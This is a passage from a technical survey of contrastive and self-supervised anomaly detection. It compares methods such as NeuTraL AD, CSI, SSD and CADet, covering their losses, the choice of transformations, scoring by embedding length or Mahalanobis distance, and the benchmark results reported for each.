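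For text, *DATE* (Manolache, Brad and Burceanu, 2021) uses word replacement as the transformation. It has a fixed list of 25 or 50 patterns, each marking which positions in a text to change, and a second network fills those positions with plausible alternatives. The main network learns to recognise which pattern was used and to tell which individual words are replacements.

Scoring a text by its pattern would take one pass through the network for each pattern. Manolache and colleagues instead feed in the unchanged text once and average the probabilities the network gives for each word being original. A low average suggests an unfamiliar text, and the individual probabilities show which words lowered it. When one topic was treated as normal and the others as OOD, this method's AUROC was 13.5 percentage points higher than the previous best on one collection of texts and 6.9 points higher on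 another.

### Comparing patches with stored negatives

De Haan and Löwe kept the contrastive loss and changed where its negatives come from. Their detector follows Contrastive Predictive Coding (CPC), the method for which van den Oord and colleagues introduced InfoNCE. It divides an image into overlapping patches and each of these into smaller ones. An encoder turns each small patch into an embedding *z*, and the task is to tell which of several embeddings comes from a particular position in the same image, *k* steps away from a given patch *t*. The loss is

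$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\log \frac{\exp(z_{t+k}^{\top} W_k z_t)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j^{\top} W_k z_t)}$$

where the matrix *W*ₖ is learned and the sum covers the true patch and 16 negatives.

They made two changes to CPC. To simplify the model, they left out the original's second network, which summarises all the patches up to *t*. They also took the test negatives from normal training images, whereas previous implementations had taken them from the same batch of test images.

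This removes the dependence on other test images. The score can still vary with the choice of 16 training patches, so an operator who needs repeatable results should store one set and reuse it.

The method used four models for each product, which predicted patches from the context above, below, to the left and to the right, and combined their losses. An image's score was the average of the highest 5% of its patch losses, which prevents a large normal background from diluting the effect of a small defect.

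The average AUROC of 90.1% on the 15 products and textures in MVTec-AD was good but not the best in 2021. CutPaste, which was trained on artificial defects designed to resemble real ones, reached 95.2%, and the best detector with a pretrained feature extractor reached 97.9%. But a contrastive model by Sohn and colleagues, which scored images with a density estimate on its features, reached only 86.5%, so using the loss as the score isn't necessarily a disadvantage.

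The patch losses also form a map of the image, with a resolution of 32 by 32 pixels in images of 768 by 768. The maps highlighted the defects in most products, but at the pixel level they were less accurate than several other methods and about as accurate as a simple autoencoder. De Haan and Löwe think that small shifts in position and the coarse resolution explain part of the gap. Good detection also doesn't guarantee that the map shows where the defect is. For screws, the highest losses often fell on the background, yet the AUROC for whole images was 89.7%, higher than CutPaste's 86.3%.

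### Learning the transformations

For sensor readings or medical records, it is often unclear which transformations would make a useful task. NeuTraL AD, the method by Qiu and colleagues whose training loss is also its anomaly score, learns them. It has *K* small networks, each of which turns an input *x* into a view, and an encoder that embeds the original input as *z*₀ and the *k*th view as *z*ₖ. Training adjusts all of them together to reduce the deterministic contrastive loss:

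$$S(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\left(1 + \sum_{j \neq k,\; j \geq 1} e^{\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_k, z_j) - \mathrm{sim}(z_k, z_0)\right)/\tau}\right)$$

For each view, the positive is the original input and the negatives are the other views of the same input. The loss is low when every view resembles the original but differs from the other views. Computing the loss requires no other inputs and no random sampling, so a trained model always gives the same input the same score.

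Suppose there are three views, the temperature is 0.5 and each view has similarity 0.5 to the original. If the views have similarity −0.1 to one another, the score is 1.41. If they have similarity 0.4, it is 2.91, not far below the 3.30 that guessing would give. The training data doesn't appear in the formula, so low similarity to it can't directly reduce the loss, as it did for the photograph of clear sky in the previous section.

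Qiu and colleagues used recordings of spoken Arabic digits to illustrate how this works. The learned transformations multiplied each spectrogram, a chart of the sound's frequencies over time, by a mask that hid parts of it. Some masks removed whole frequency bands, and one emphasised the middle frequencies early in the recording. After training, the embeddings of normal recordings not used in training formed a separate cluster for each mask, while those of anomalous recordings overlapped. This overlap raises the loss, which is why training separated the two histograms of scores described earlier.

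They tested the method one-vs-rest on five time-series datasets. The table shows its average AUROC, that of a classifier trained to recognise transformations they designed by hand, and the best result among the other methods.

| Data | NeuTraL AD | Hand-designed transformations | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken Arabic digits | 98.9% | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Aircraft-handling signals | 94.5% | 78.4% | 91.5% |
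| Pen movements | 99.3% | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| Epilepsy data | 92.6% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| Racket sports | 86.5% | 87.7% | 84.7% |

Qiu and colleagues' most striking result was on epilepsy data, where their method scored 92.6%. The strongest alternative they tested, DROCC, scored 85.8%, which is 6.8 points lower. They present the improvement as 10 points by comparing their method with a model that reconstructs the series, which scored 82.6%. The recordings came from healthy people who walked, ran, sawed or imitated a seizure, so the result is weak evidence that the method can detect real seizures.

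The hand-designed transformations scored 1.2 points higher than NeuTraL AD on the racket-sports data, recorded with smartwatches during badminton and squash, but 16.1 points lower on the aircraft-handling signals. Learning the transformations therefore seems most useful when there is no good reason to prefer particular ones.

These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Qiu and colleagues used 10% of the test set to choose how the transformation networks modify their input, and an operator often has no labelled anomalies to guide that choice. They found that the choice mattered less with more transformations. Performance levelled off at around ten transformations and varied more between runs with four or fewer.

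### When every input gets the same loss

When the transformations are learned during training, they can make the task trivial. Qiu and colleagues proved that two older losses allow this, so they introduced a new one.

Their Proposition 1 concerns transformation prediction. Suppose that transformation 1 replaces every input with one fixed pattern, transformation 2 with another, and so on. The classifier can then identify the transformation perfectly without any information about the input. If it outputs *C* for the right answer and 0 for the others, the total loss is

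$$K \log\left(1 + (K-1)e^{-C}\right)$$

which approaches zero as *C* grows. With 12 transformations and *C* = 10, it is 0.006 for cars, X-rays and random noise alike. Training would appear to have succeeded, but AUROC would be 50%.

Proposition 2 concerns SimCLR. If both transformations leave the input unchanged, its two views are identical and so are their embeddings, which makes alignment perfect. A flexible enough encoder can spread the embeddings of different inputs just as well as before, so the loss is as low as it can be.

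Qiu and colleagues conclude that normal and abnormal inputs then get the same loss, but this is exactly true only if the negative term is also the same for every input. Otherwise, an OOD input unlike the reference data could get a lower loss than a normal one, as with the clear sky.

Proposition 3 states that neither solution minimises NeuTraL AD's loss. If all views are copies of the original, the model can't distinguish the original from the other views, and the loss is *K* log *K*, the same as for random guessing. For two views and a temperature of 1, this is 1.386. Placing the two views' embeddings opposite each other and at right angles to the original's reduces it to 0.627. The proof also shows that a small change to the embeddings would lower the loss for the fixed patterns in Proposition 1.

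The proposition still allows some useless solutions. The loss depends only on how the embeddings of an input and its views are arranged relative to one another. If the networks produced the arrangement with a loss of 0.627 for every possible input, the model would do better than guessing but give every input the same score. The same would be true of the best possible arrangement, so a sufficiently flexible network can minimise this loss without learning anything about the data.

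Qiu and colleagues write that their method needs no restrictions on the transformation networks, but the networks in their experiments have no bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. Without biases, it is harder for a network to collapse, which means producing the same output for every input. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust* (2025) notes that Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal data close to one point, also relies on removing biases to prevent collapse. The separated histograms show that NeuTraL AD did not collapse on the spoken digits, but collapse still needs to be checked for on each new data set.

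One simple check for collapse is whether the loss after training is below *K* log *K*, where *K* is the number of transformations. Chen, Feng and Wirjanto (2023), in *Harnessing Contrastive Learning and Neural Transformation for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, used it for CNT, a detector that adds NeuTraL AD's loss to a measure of how much a time series has changed from its recent past. They give the limit for six transformations as 4.67, which uses base-10 logarithms. With natural logarithms, which most machine-learning software uses, the limit is 10.75. Their loss was below both figures, so it passed with either logarithm. Passing rules out a collapse in which the transformed copies are all identical, but not one in which they have the same fixed arrangement for every input. An operator can detect the second kind by checking whether the loss varies between very different inputs.

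### Matching the parts of a table row

Views of a table row can be made by splitting it into parts, without transforming any values. In *Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data with Internal Contrastive Learning* (2022), Shenkar and Wolf trained a model to match one part of a row with the rest of it. Like NeuTraL AD, their method computes its contrastive loss from one row at a time and scores new rows by that loss.

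Suppose each row describes a car by its length, width, weight, power and top speed. A window of two adjacent columns can take four positions. At the first position, the model receives the weight, power and top speed and must pick out the missing pair, length and width. The alternatives are the other three pairs from the same row: width and weight, weight and power, and power and top speed. The model repeats this for every position.

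One network embeds the contents of window *j* as *p*ⱼ, and another embeds the remaining columns as *q*ⱼ. If there are *m* positions, the score is the average loss over all of them:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} -\log \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot p_j/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp(q_j \cdot p_i/\tau)}$$

The window that belongs with *q*ⱼ is the positive, and the other windows in the row are the negatives. A row that combines the length of a small car with the weight of a lorry should have a high loss, even if each value is common on its own, because the model has learned which lengths and weights occur together.

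Xu's *Source code for deepod.models.tabular.icl* implements the method, partly adapting Shenkar and Wolf's code. It uses windows of two columns for tables with up to 40 columns and windows of ten for tables with 41 to 160. For wider tables, the window grows with the table so that the number of window positions stays at 151, 201 or 401. The default temperature is 0.01, so a difference of 0.05 in similarity changes a candidate's weight by a factor of about 148. The method needs at least three columns.

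Because the windows contain adjacent columns, reordering a table's columns changes which values the model has to match. Column order is often arbitrary, so it is worth testing whether a few different orders change the scores much.

*Fascinating Supervisory Signals and Where to Find Them* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SLAD, which also uses parts of a row but has no positives or negatives. SLAD picks random sets of columns and converts them all to lists of the same length. The network then predicts the relative sizes of the original sets, and the score is the total mismatch between the predicted and true distributions of sizes. On a thyroid data set, SLAD achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the best earlier method.

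### Data type, cost and recent results

In practice, these objectives differ mainly in the data they suit, what they need besides the input, and how much computation each score takes.

| Objective | Main data type | Other inputs needed for a score | Work for one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR loss | Images | A batch or stored negatives | Two views, plus the negatives |
| Transformation prediction | Images, or other data with suitable transformations | None | One pass per transformation, so 72 for Golan and El-Yaniv |
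| CPC on patches | Images with local defects | Stored normal patches | Many overlapping patches and four models |
| NeuTraL AD | Time series and tables | None | The input and *K* views, with about *K* times the memory of a single-view method |
| Internal contrastive learning | Tables | None | Every window position in the row |

Qiu and colleagues did not expect NeuTraL AD to help with images, where hand-designed transformations already worked well. On tabular data, it reached an F1 score of 60.3% on the arrhythmia set, compared with 52.0% for GOAD, but only 99.1% compared with 98.9% on one of the network-intrusion sets. It also used far fewer transformations than GOAD.

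NeuTraL AD did less well in later tests on time series. In the wider tests by Sánchez-Ferrera and colleagues, its average one-vs-rest AUROC was 70.2%, well below its results on the five original data sets. In a 2025 revision of the CNT paper, Chen and colleagues compared NeuTraL AD with CNT on five industrial data sets, using the best F1 that any threshold could give. CNT scored slightly higher on a water-treatment system (77.1% against 76.1%) and much higher on an industrial control system (50.0% against 32.0%). The task favoured CNT because it involved finding abnormal moments within a series, whereas Qiu and colleagues designed NeuTraL AD to judge whole series.

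In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues tested a version of CNT that only compared each window of time with its recent past. Adding negatives from the batch lowered its F1 on all five data sets. On the industrial control system, it fell from 48.9% to 15.4%. The researchers argue that most windows in the training data are normal, so using them as negatives pushes apart windows that should be similar. This problem affects training as well as scoring, so storing a fixed set of test negatives would not fully solve it.

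For tabular data, simpler methods are hard to beat. *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection* (2023) tested several training tasks on 26 data sets and found that the learned features were no better for detection than the raw columns. It attributed this to irrelevant features that the neural networks introduced. It tested the features rather than the losses, so its results don't establish how well the losses work as scores.

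Wei and Armanfard (2026), in *ICLAD*, ran a broader comparison on 57 data sets, with GOAD, NeuTraL AD, internal contrastive learning and SLAD among the methods tested. When the training data contained only normal rows, their own model, ICLAD, had the highest average AUROC, 84.0%. They train it once on millions of synthetic detection problems, and it then scores new rows by comparing them with a table of normal ones, without further training. A variant of nearest-neighbour detection, which scores a row by its distance to similar training rows, was not significantly worse. Counting both training and scoring time, only the classical methods were faster than ICLAD. A nearest-neighbour method is therefore a sensible first choice for tables, since it needs no neural network and provides a baseline for judging a loss-based detector that needs more computation.

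## Choosing the transformations

Unless a model learns its own transformations, someone has to choose them, and the choice determines which anomalies can raise the loss. Suppose a program makes positives by recolouring photographs of cars. Training rewards the model for giving a car and its recoloured copy the same embedding, so the model learns to ignore colour. A car in a colour that no factory uses will then probably have an ordinary loss. If the recoloured copies serve as negatives instead, the model has to represent colour to distinguish them from the original.

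Negatives made from the test image itself also change which inputs get a low loss. Suppose an image's negatives are its three rotated copies and the temperature is 0.5. If two crops of a car have similarity 0.9 to each other and −0.1 to the rotated copies, the loss is 0.34. A photograph of clear sky looks much the same at any angle, so its crops might have similarity 0.95 to each other and 0.9 to the rotated copies, which gives a loss of 1.31. The sky passed as normal when the negatives were cars, but with rotated copies a threshold could easily catch it. A lorry might still pass, because a model that can distinguish upright cars from rotated ones can probably do the same for lorries.

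### Rotated copies as negatives

SimCLR's creators had found that some transformations, including rotation, can make the learned features worse for classification when they are used for positives. CSI, the detector by Tack and colleagues, uses such transformations for negatives instead. It starts with a set $\mathcal{S}$ of shifting transformations, one of which leaves the image unchanged. For natural photographs, the set is rotation by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. CSI makes all four versions of every image in the batch *B*, then applies the SimCLR loss as if each version were a separate image:

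$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con-SI}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimCLR}}\Big(\bigcup_{S\in\mathcal{S}} \{S(x) : x \in B\}\Big)$$

Two random crops of an upright car are still positives for each other, but crops of the same car on its side are now negatives for them. Tack and colleagues used batches of 512 images, made up of 128 photographs in four versions each. Each image is cropped twice, so every view has one positive and 1,022 negatives, six of which come from its own photograph.

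CSI also trains a classifier on top of the encoder to recognise which rotation each view received, the same kind of task that Golan and El-Yaniv used. CSI adds the classifier's loss to the contrastive loss with equal weight.

In one-vs-rest tests on CIFAR-10, plain SimCLR had an average AUROC of 87.9%. Adding rotated negatives raised it to 91.6%, and adding the classifier as well raised it to 94.3%. The classifier without the contrastive loss reached 88.6%. Each version used its own detection score rather than the training loss, so the differences partly reflect the scoring.

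The choice of positives mattered even more. When Tack and colleagues removed random crops from plain SimCLR, AUROC fell to 55.7%, barely above chance. Without crops, both views show the whole object, so the model can probably match them without learning much about it. Removing the colour changes or greyscale conversion lowered AUROC to 78–79%.

CSI's crops can be as small as 8% of the image, which may be too small for some uses. For example, a crop that cuts off the neck of a bottle trains the model to treat bottles with and without necks as similar. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) keeps at least 80% of the image in each crop, so that positives differ little in content.

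### OOD-ness

Tack and colleagues proposed a way to pick a shifting transformation without any OOD data. They train plain SimCLR on normal images, transform some normal images, and measure how well the detector separates the transformed copies from the originals. They call this AUROC the transformation's OOD-ness. The table compares each transformation's OOD-ness with the AUROC on real OOD classes when they added that transformation to SimCLR to create either positives or negatives.

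| Transformation | OOD-ness | AUROC when used for positives | AUROC when used for negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain SimCLR) | – | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled image parts | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Erased patch | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Edge filter | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

The two transformations with the highest OOD-ness were also the best negatives and the worst positives. The ranking is less reliable further down, where erasing a patch came third in OOD-ness but fifth as a negative. But the last four differ by only one percentage point as negatives, so their order matters little. Combining rotation with noise, blur or shuffling added at most 0.4 points.

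Rotation fails on textures. Tack and colleagues trained on texture photographs and used photographs of textiles as OOD inputs. Rotation had an OOD-ness of 50.6%, and using rotated images as negatives lowered AUROC from 70.3% to 65.9%. Noise had an OOD-ness of 75.7%, and using noisy images as negatives instead raised AUROC to 80.1%.

Rotated images can be poor negatives when the training data are textures. Turning a photograph of stripes on its side changes the image, but stripes at the new angle may be just as common in the training data. If that holds for every texture, the rotated photographs have the same distribution as the originals, so no score can separate the two groups and OOD-ness is 50% for any detector. Training with rotated negatives then makes the model push apart images that are equally normal.

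Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, found the same weakness in industrial images. CSI's AUROC was only 65.6% on MVTec-AD, where many products look normal at any angle.

Besides high OOD-ness, Tack and colleagues want the transformed images to remain meaningful, which OOD-ness doesn't measure. A transformation that turned every photograph into static would score close to 100%, but a model could recognise static without learning anything about cars.

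*Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* (Rafiee, Gholamipoorfard and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence for this second condition. The researchers trained detectors on CIFAR-10, with and without negatives made from a separate collection of photographs. The average AUROC over eight OOD sets was 89.5% without negatives, 94.3% when the negatives were rotated photographs, and 88.9% when they were photographs with randomly shuffled pixels.

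### Transformations matched to the test anomalies

Researchers usually know which anomalies a benchmark contains, and this knowledge can influence their choice of transformations. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, argue that such choices create an "illusion of success" for self-supervised anomaly detection. They compared 13 transformations on 420 detection tasks, using three detectors:

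- a classifier that predicts the transformation
- a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore the original image from a transformed copy
- DeepSAD, which maps normal images close to one point and transformed images away from it

In 360 of the tasks, one class was normal and another was OOD. In the other 60, the researchers made the anomalies by erasing a patch of a normal image, turning the image upside down or inverting its colours. The table shows the transformation classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10. Of the three detectors, this one is the most similar to those in the previous section, because its score is the probability it assigns to the correct transformation.

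| Transformation used in training | Erased patch | Upside down | Inverted colours | Another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a patch | 79.7% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| Turning upside down | 63.9% | 95.9% | 83.6% | 78.0% |
| Inverting colours | 64.5% | 71.7% | 99.4% | 75.3% |
| Rotation, flip and shift combined | 76.0% | 94.4% | 88.1% | 86.3% |

For each artificial anomaly, the best transformation was the one that had produced it. The other two detectors showed the same pattern. A poorly matched transformation could be worse than none. When the anomalies were erased patches, nine of the 13 transformations made the autoencoder significantly worse than an ordinary one, and only the three that altered a small part of the image improved it. Training with erased patches helped when the patches were up to 40% of the image's width but hurt when they were 60% or more. The patches in the test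 anomalies averaged 19% of the width.

A transformation can also raise average performance while making some anomalies harder to detect. With aeroplanes as the normal class, training DeepSAD on rotated aeroplanes raised its average AUROC but made it worse at detecting cars and lorries, which it had detected easily without the rotated images. Yoo and colleagues think that DeepSAD learned from the rotated aeroplanes to detect other things photographed against the sky, such as birds.

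A simple case that Mirzaei and colleagues analyse helps to explain these results. Suppose that normal inputs are spread evenly in all directions around a central point, with a standard deviation of 1. Real anomalies have the same spread around a point at distance *d*, and the artificial ones around a point at distance *d*′. Let θ be the angle between the directions of these two points from the normal centre. The best classifier for separating normal inputs from artificial anomalies puts its boundary halfway between them. Leaving out the adversarial noise that Mirzaei and colleagues also consider, the share of real anomalies it misses is

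$$\Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} - d\cos\theta\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If both distances are 4, the classifier misses 2% of real anomalies when the directions match, 50% when they are 60 degrees apart and 98% when they are at right angles. If the directions match but the artificial anomalies are twice as far away, it misses 50%. A contrastive model is more complicated than this classifier, but it also learns from its negatives which differences to represent.

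The experiments by Yoo and colleagues show clearly that the match between transformation and anomaly matters, but they are limited as criticism of published results. None of the three detectors they tested is contrastive, although CSI's results on textures agree with their findings. Their 60 artificial tasks allowed a perfect match, which is unlikely with real anomalies. When the anomalies are other classes, nobody can say in advance which transformation matches them, so calling a transformation a good match partly just means that it worked. Yoo and colleagues also don't estimate how much of any published improvement came from choosing transformations with the test anomalies in mind.

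Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2026) report in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection (Abstract Reprint)* that many recent studies of anomaly detection in graphs still used labels to select their settings. For time series, Sánchez-Ferrera and colleagues warn that hand-made transformations need domain expertise and may transfer poorly to other problems.

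*ProtoX-AD* (2026) openly designs some of its transformations to resemble the anomalies it targets, such as leaks. This is reasonable for an operator who only wants to find leaks, but the results are weak evidence that the method would detect faults nobody anticipated.

### How far normal data can guide the choice

One reply to this criticism is that normal data is enough to choose the transformations. Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2021), in *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, searched for the combination of seven transformations, and the weight of each, that gave the lowest classification loss on held-out normal images. With CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as OOD, this gave an AUROC of 93.1%, compared with 90.4% when they used all seven with equal weights. Tuning on a large collection of other photographs as examples of OOD data raised it only to 93.2%.

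This is good evidence that generic OOD images add little, but it doesn't show how much knowledge of the actual test anomalies would add. The method also needs class labels for the normal images, which many operators don't have.

Mirzaei and colleagues choose transformations without labels. They use an encoder pretrained on ImageNet to measure how far each transformation moves the normal data. The further a transformation moves the data, the more often they use it. Their detector reached an AUROC of 96.9% on CIFAR-10 and 95.9% on MVTec-AD. The same detector reached 87.9% and 64.3% with rotation alone, and 83.9% and 95.0% with patches cut out and pasted elsewhere in the image. But people supply the candidate transformations, so their knowledge of the benchmark can still influence the choice.

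A transformation that helps one training method may hurt another. On CIFAR-10, rotation lowered this detector's AUROC from 91.4% to 87.9%, although it had raised CSI's.

Other measures on normal data are less dependable:

- Rafiee and colleagues found that the better a detector distinguished held-out normal images from its training images, the better it detected OOD inputs. The negatives that did best on this measure gave the highest AUROC on CIFAR-100 but not on textures. Selecting for this kind of sensitivity could also increase false alarms, since the held-out images are normal.
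- *Self-supervised Representation Learning for Reliable Robotic Monitoring of Fruit Anomalies* (2021) compared accuracy on the training task with success at finding bad fruit. The correlation was positive on every data set for one transformation, which randomises colour channels, but negative on one data set for the others. High accuracy on the training task is therefore not a safe reason to prefer a transformation.

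No method that uses only normal data can find the best transformation for every kind of anomaly. Yoo and colleagues created artificial tasks with the same normal images but different anomalies, which had erased patches, were upside down or had inverted colours. Any such method would have to choose the same transformation for all three tasks, but the best one was different for each.

Combining rotation, flip and shift can be a good compromise. This combination was never the best on the artificial anomalies, but it had the highest average AUROC with the transformation classifier, at 86.2% compared with 81.1% for the next best. It also had the highest average for DeepSAD, but not for the autoencoder.

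Another option is to use unlabelled data that contains some anomalies. *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2023) adjusts a parameter of a transformation, such as the angle of a rotation, until the original and transformed training images together resemble the unlabelled data. This method outperformed the alternatives on 41 tasks. *DSV* (Yoo and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea to choose between models that are already trained.

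Both methods use the anomalies in the unlabelled data, though neither uses labels. If that data contained only normal inputs, the 2023 tuning method would tend to favour transformations that barely change the inputs, because the transformed inputs would then match the data best.

### Training without shifted copies

An operator who can't find a suitable shifting transformation can train without one. In *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)*, Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues keep the embeddings of normal inputs close together by rescaling the encoder's output to length 1 before it enters the projection head. They apply this to SimCLR and to SimSiam, which trains on positives alone.

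On one-vs-rest CIFAR-10, the modified SimSiam reached an AUROC of 91.7%, compared with 86.3% for plain SimCLR and 90.7% for SimCLR with shifted negatives. Its advantage was larger when 10% of the training data were anomalies. It then reached 86.3%, compared with 65.6% for plain SimCLR and 79.6% for SimCLR with shifted negatives. On Fashion-MNIST with the same share of anomalies in training, SimCLR with shifted negatives did better than the modified SimSiam, reaching 78.7% compared with 75.3%.

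These scores are distances between features, not losses, and the operator still has to choose transformations for positives.

### Selecting without the test anomalies

The evidence suggests a procedure that uses only normal data and artificial anomalies:

1. List the differences that the detector should ignore and those it should notice, before looking at any test results. Use a transformation for positives only if it imitates a difference on the first list. If an unusual colour could be a fault, for example, leave out colour changes.
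2. Train a plain model with these positives, and keep some normal data aside.
3. Measure the OOD-ness of each candidate for negatives on the held-out data, using the score that the finished detector will use. Reject candidates close to 50%, and look at examples of the rest to reject any that destroy the content of the image.
4. Train a detector with each remaining candidate, and with a few combinations. Test them all, along with the plain model, on several kinds of artificial anomaly that none of them saw in training. Prefer the one whose worst result is best, because the real anomalies may resemble any of these kinds or none of them.
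5. Fix the choice before testing on real anomalies, and report the results for every transformation tried. If the results lead to another round of selection, use new anomalies for the next test.

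## Computing the score and setting the alarm threshold

After training, an operator has to turn the network's output for each new image into an anomaly score, then decide how high the score must be to raise an alarm. The training loss seems the natural score, but the best-known contrastive detectors for images use something else. Their reasons are easier to see if the loss is split into two parts, as Draganov and colleagues do. With temperature τ, the SimCLR loss for view *i* and its partner *j* is

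$$\ell_{i,j} = \underbrace{-\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau}_{\text{attractive part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log \sum_{k\neq i} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau\right)}_{\text{repulsive part}}$$

The attractive part rises when the two views of an image disagree, so it could serve as an anomaly score by itself. The repulsive part is less suitable because it changes with the batch, and an OOD input can lower it just by being unlike the negatives. Sánchez-Ferrera and colleagues train with a loss that compares each time series with others in its batch, but they score a new series using only its own views.

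Both parts also ignore an embedding's length, which is a useful signal. Some detectors therefore drop the loss and measure how far a new image lies from the training data. CADet, described below, keeps the two similarities but combines them differently.

### Distance to the training data

CSI, the detector by Tack and colleagues, compares a new image *x* with every training image *x*ₘ and multiplies the highest similarity by the length of the new image's embedding:

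$$s_{\text{con}}(x) = \max_m\, \mathrm{sim}\big(z(x_m), z(x)\big)\cdot \lVert z(x)\rVert$$

A high value means the image is familiar. In one-vs-rest tests on CIFAR-10, similarity alone gave an AUROC of 90.1%, length alone 92.7%, and the product 93.3%. On 30 ImageNet classes, the figures were 83.2%, 88.6% and 89.3%. Length is therefore the stronger signal, and multiplying it by similarity improves the AUROC slightly.

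The full CSI score sums this product over the four rotations of the image, comparing each with training images rotated the same way, then adds the rotation classifier's output for the correct rotation. This version reached an average AUROC of 94.3% on CIFAR-10, but it did worse on some pairs of classes. With cats as the normal class, AUROC was only 67.0% for detecting dogs, although it was 90.3% for detecting cats when dogs were normal.

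CSI can take a lot of compute to run. Averaging the score over 40 random views instead of 4 raised AUROC from 92.2% to 94.1%. But the detector doesn't need to store every training image. Tack and colleagues clustered the training embeddings and kept only the cluster centres. With 1% as many centres as training images, AUROC was 94.2%.

### Why familiar images have longer embeddings

Surprisingly, the length of an embedding is useful as a score even though the loss depends only on its direction. Tack and colleagues suspected that training lengthens embeddings because this is an easy way to make two views more similar. Suppose two views have embeddings (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.60. If training moves them to (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5), they are as far apart as before, but their similarity is 0.98. Le-Gia and Ahn (2023) proved a general version of this in *Understanding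 Normalization in Contrastive Representation Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If the embeddings of an image's views have a normal distribution with a fixed spread, their expected similarity rises with the length of their mean.

Draganov and colleagues give another reason. Because the loss ignores length, its gradient is at right angles to the embedding. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step in that direction makes the embedding longer. An embedding of length 3 that moves sideways by 0.4 grows to 3.03. Common kinds of input get the most steps, so they end up with the longest embeddings, and inputs unlike anything in training tend to get short ones. In their experiments, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave slightly shorter embeddings to new CIFAR-10 images than to its training images, and much shorter ones to CIFAR-100 images. The same happened when they swapped the two data sets.

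Le-Gia and Ahn's measurements seem to contradict this. Embedding lengths rose for a few epochs and then gradually fell for both normal and OOD images, with normal images ending up with longer embeddings. The fall was probably due to weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks a network's weights during training. When Draganov and colleagues switched it off, SimCLR's embeddings kept growing.

This account also predicts false alarms on rare but normal inputs. In a simulation where some classes were much more common than others, Draganov and colleagues found that the rare classes had shorter embeddings. If 10% of the training cars are green, a length-based score may rate green cars as more anomalous than red ones, even though both are normal.

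### Mahalanobis distance

A detector can also measure distance from the training data as a whole. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, train a network with the SimCLR loss, rescale its features to length 1, and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ over the training data. The anomaly score of an image with features *z* is the Mahalanobis distance (squared, in their formula):

$$s(x) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

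The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the mean relative to how much the training data varies in each direction. Suppose normal features have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An image 3 units from the mean in the first direction scores 1, which is typical, while one 3 units away in the second scores 36. The Euclidean distance is 3 for both.

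Sehwag and colleagues tested each direction in feature space separately, with CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as OOD. The directions in which the normal features varied most were the worst at separating the two data sets. Euclidean distance gives those directions the most weight, while Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. They also tried splitting the training data into clusters and measuring the distance to the nearest one, but a single cluster worked best for the last layer of features.

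With CIFAR-10 as normal, SSD's AUROC was 90.6% for CIFAR-100 and 99.6% for photographed house numbers. It fell to 69.6% when CIFAR-100 was normal and CIFAR-10 was OOD. On ImageNet, it was 95.4% for textures but 45.2% for ImageNet-O, which is slightly worse than guessing. ImageNet-O contains unseen classes chosen to be hard for ImageNet detectors, and a network trained with labels reached 75.5% on it.

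The detector's AUROC on ImageNet-O was 45.2% because it scored images by their distance from the centre of the normal data, even though its features distinguished ImageNet-O from that data quite well. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the detector one example image from each ImageNet-O class, and subtracted the distance to those examples from the distance to the normal data, AUROC rose to 89.4%. An operator who doesn't know which OOD inputs to expect can't make this correction.

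Later work has refined these distances without returning to the loss:

- *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compared many pretrained image models. In most settings, a relative Mahalanobis distance did better than the standard one. It subtracts the distance to the data as a whole from the distance to the nearest class, so it needs class labels. Models with higher classification accuracy were not reliably better detectors.
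- *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2025) scores an image by its cosine similarity to the *k* nearest training images.
- *TRACE* (2026), a detector for graphs, uses the average distance to the *k* nearest training graphs. It measures this in the embeddings that the contrastive loss shapes directly, whereas SSD uses the encoder's features.

### CADet: adding the two similarities

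Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *CADet*, kept both of the quantities in the contrastive loss. They make *n* random views of a test image, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and compare them with each other and with views of *R* reference images that the network did not train on. The in-similarity and out-similarity are the two averages:

$$m^{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{sim}(x_i,x_j), \qquad m^{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{n^2R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{sim}\big(x_i,\,x^{(r)}_j\big)$$

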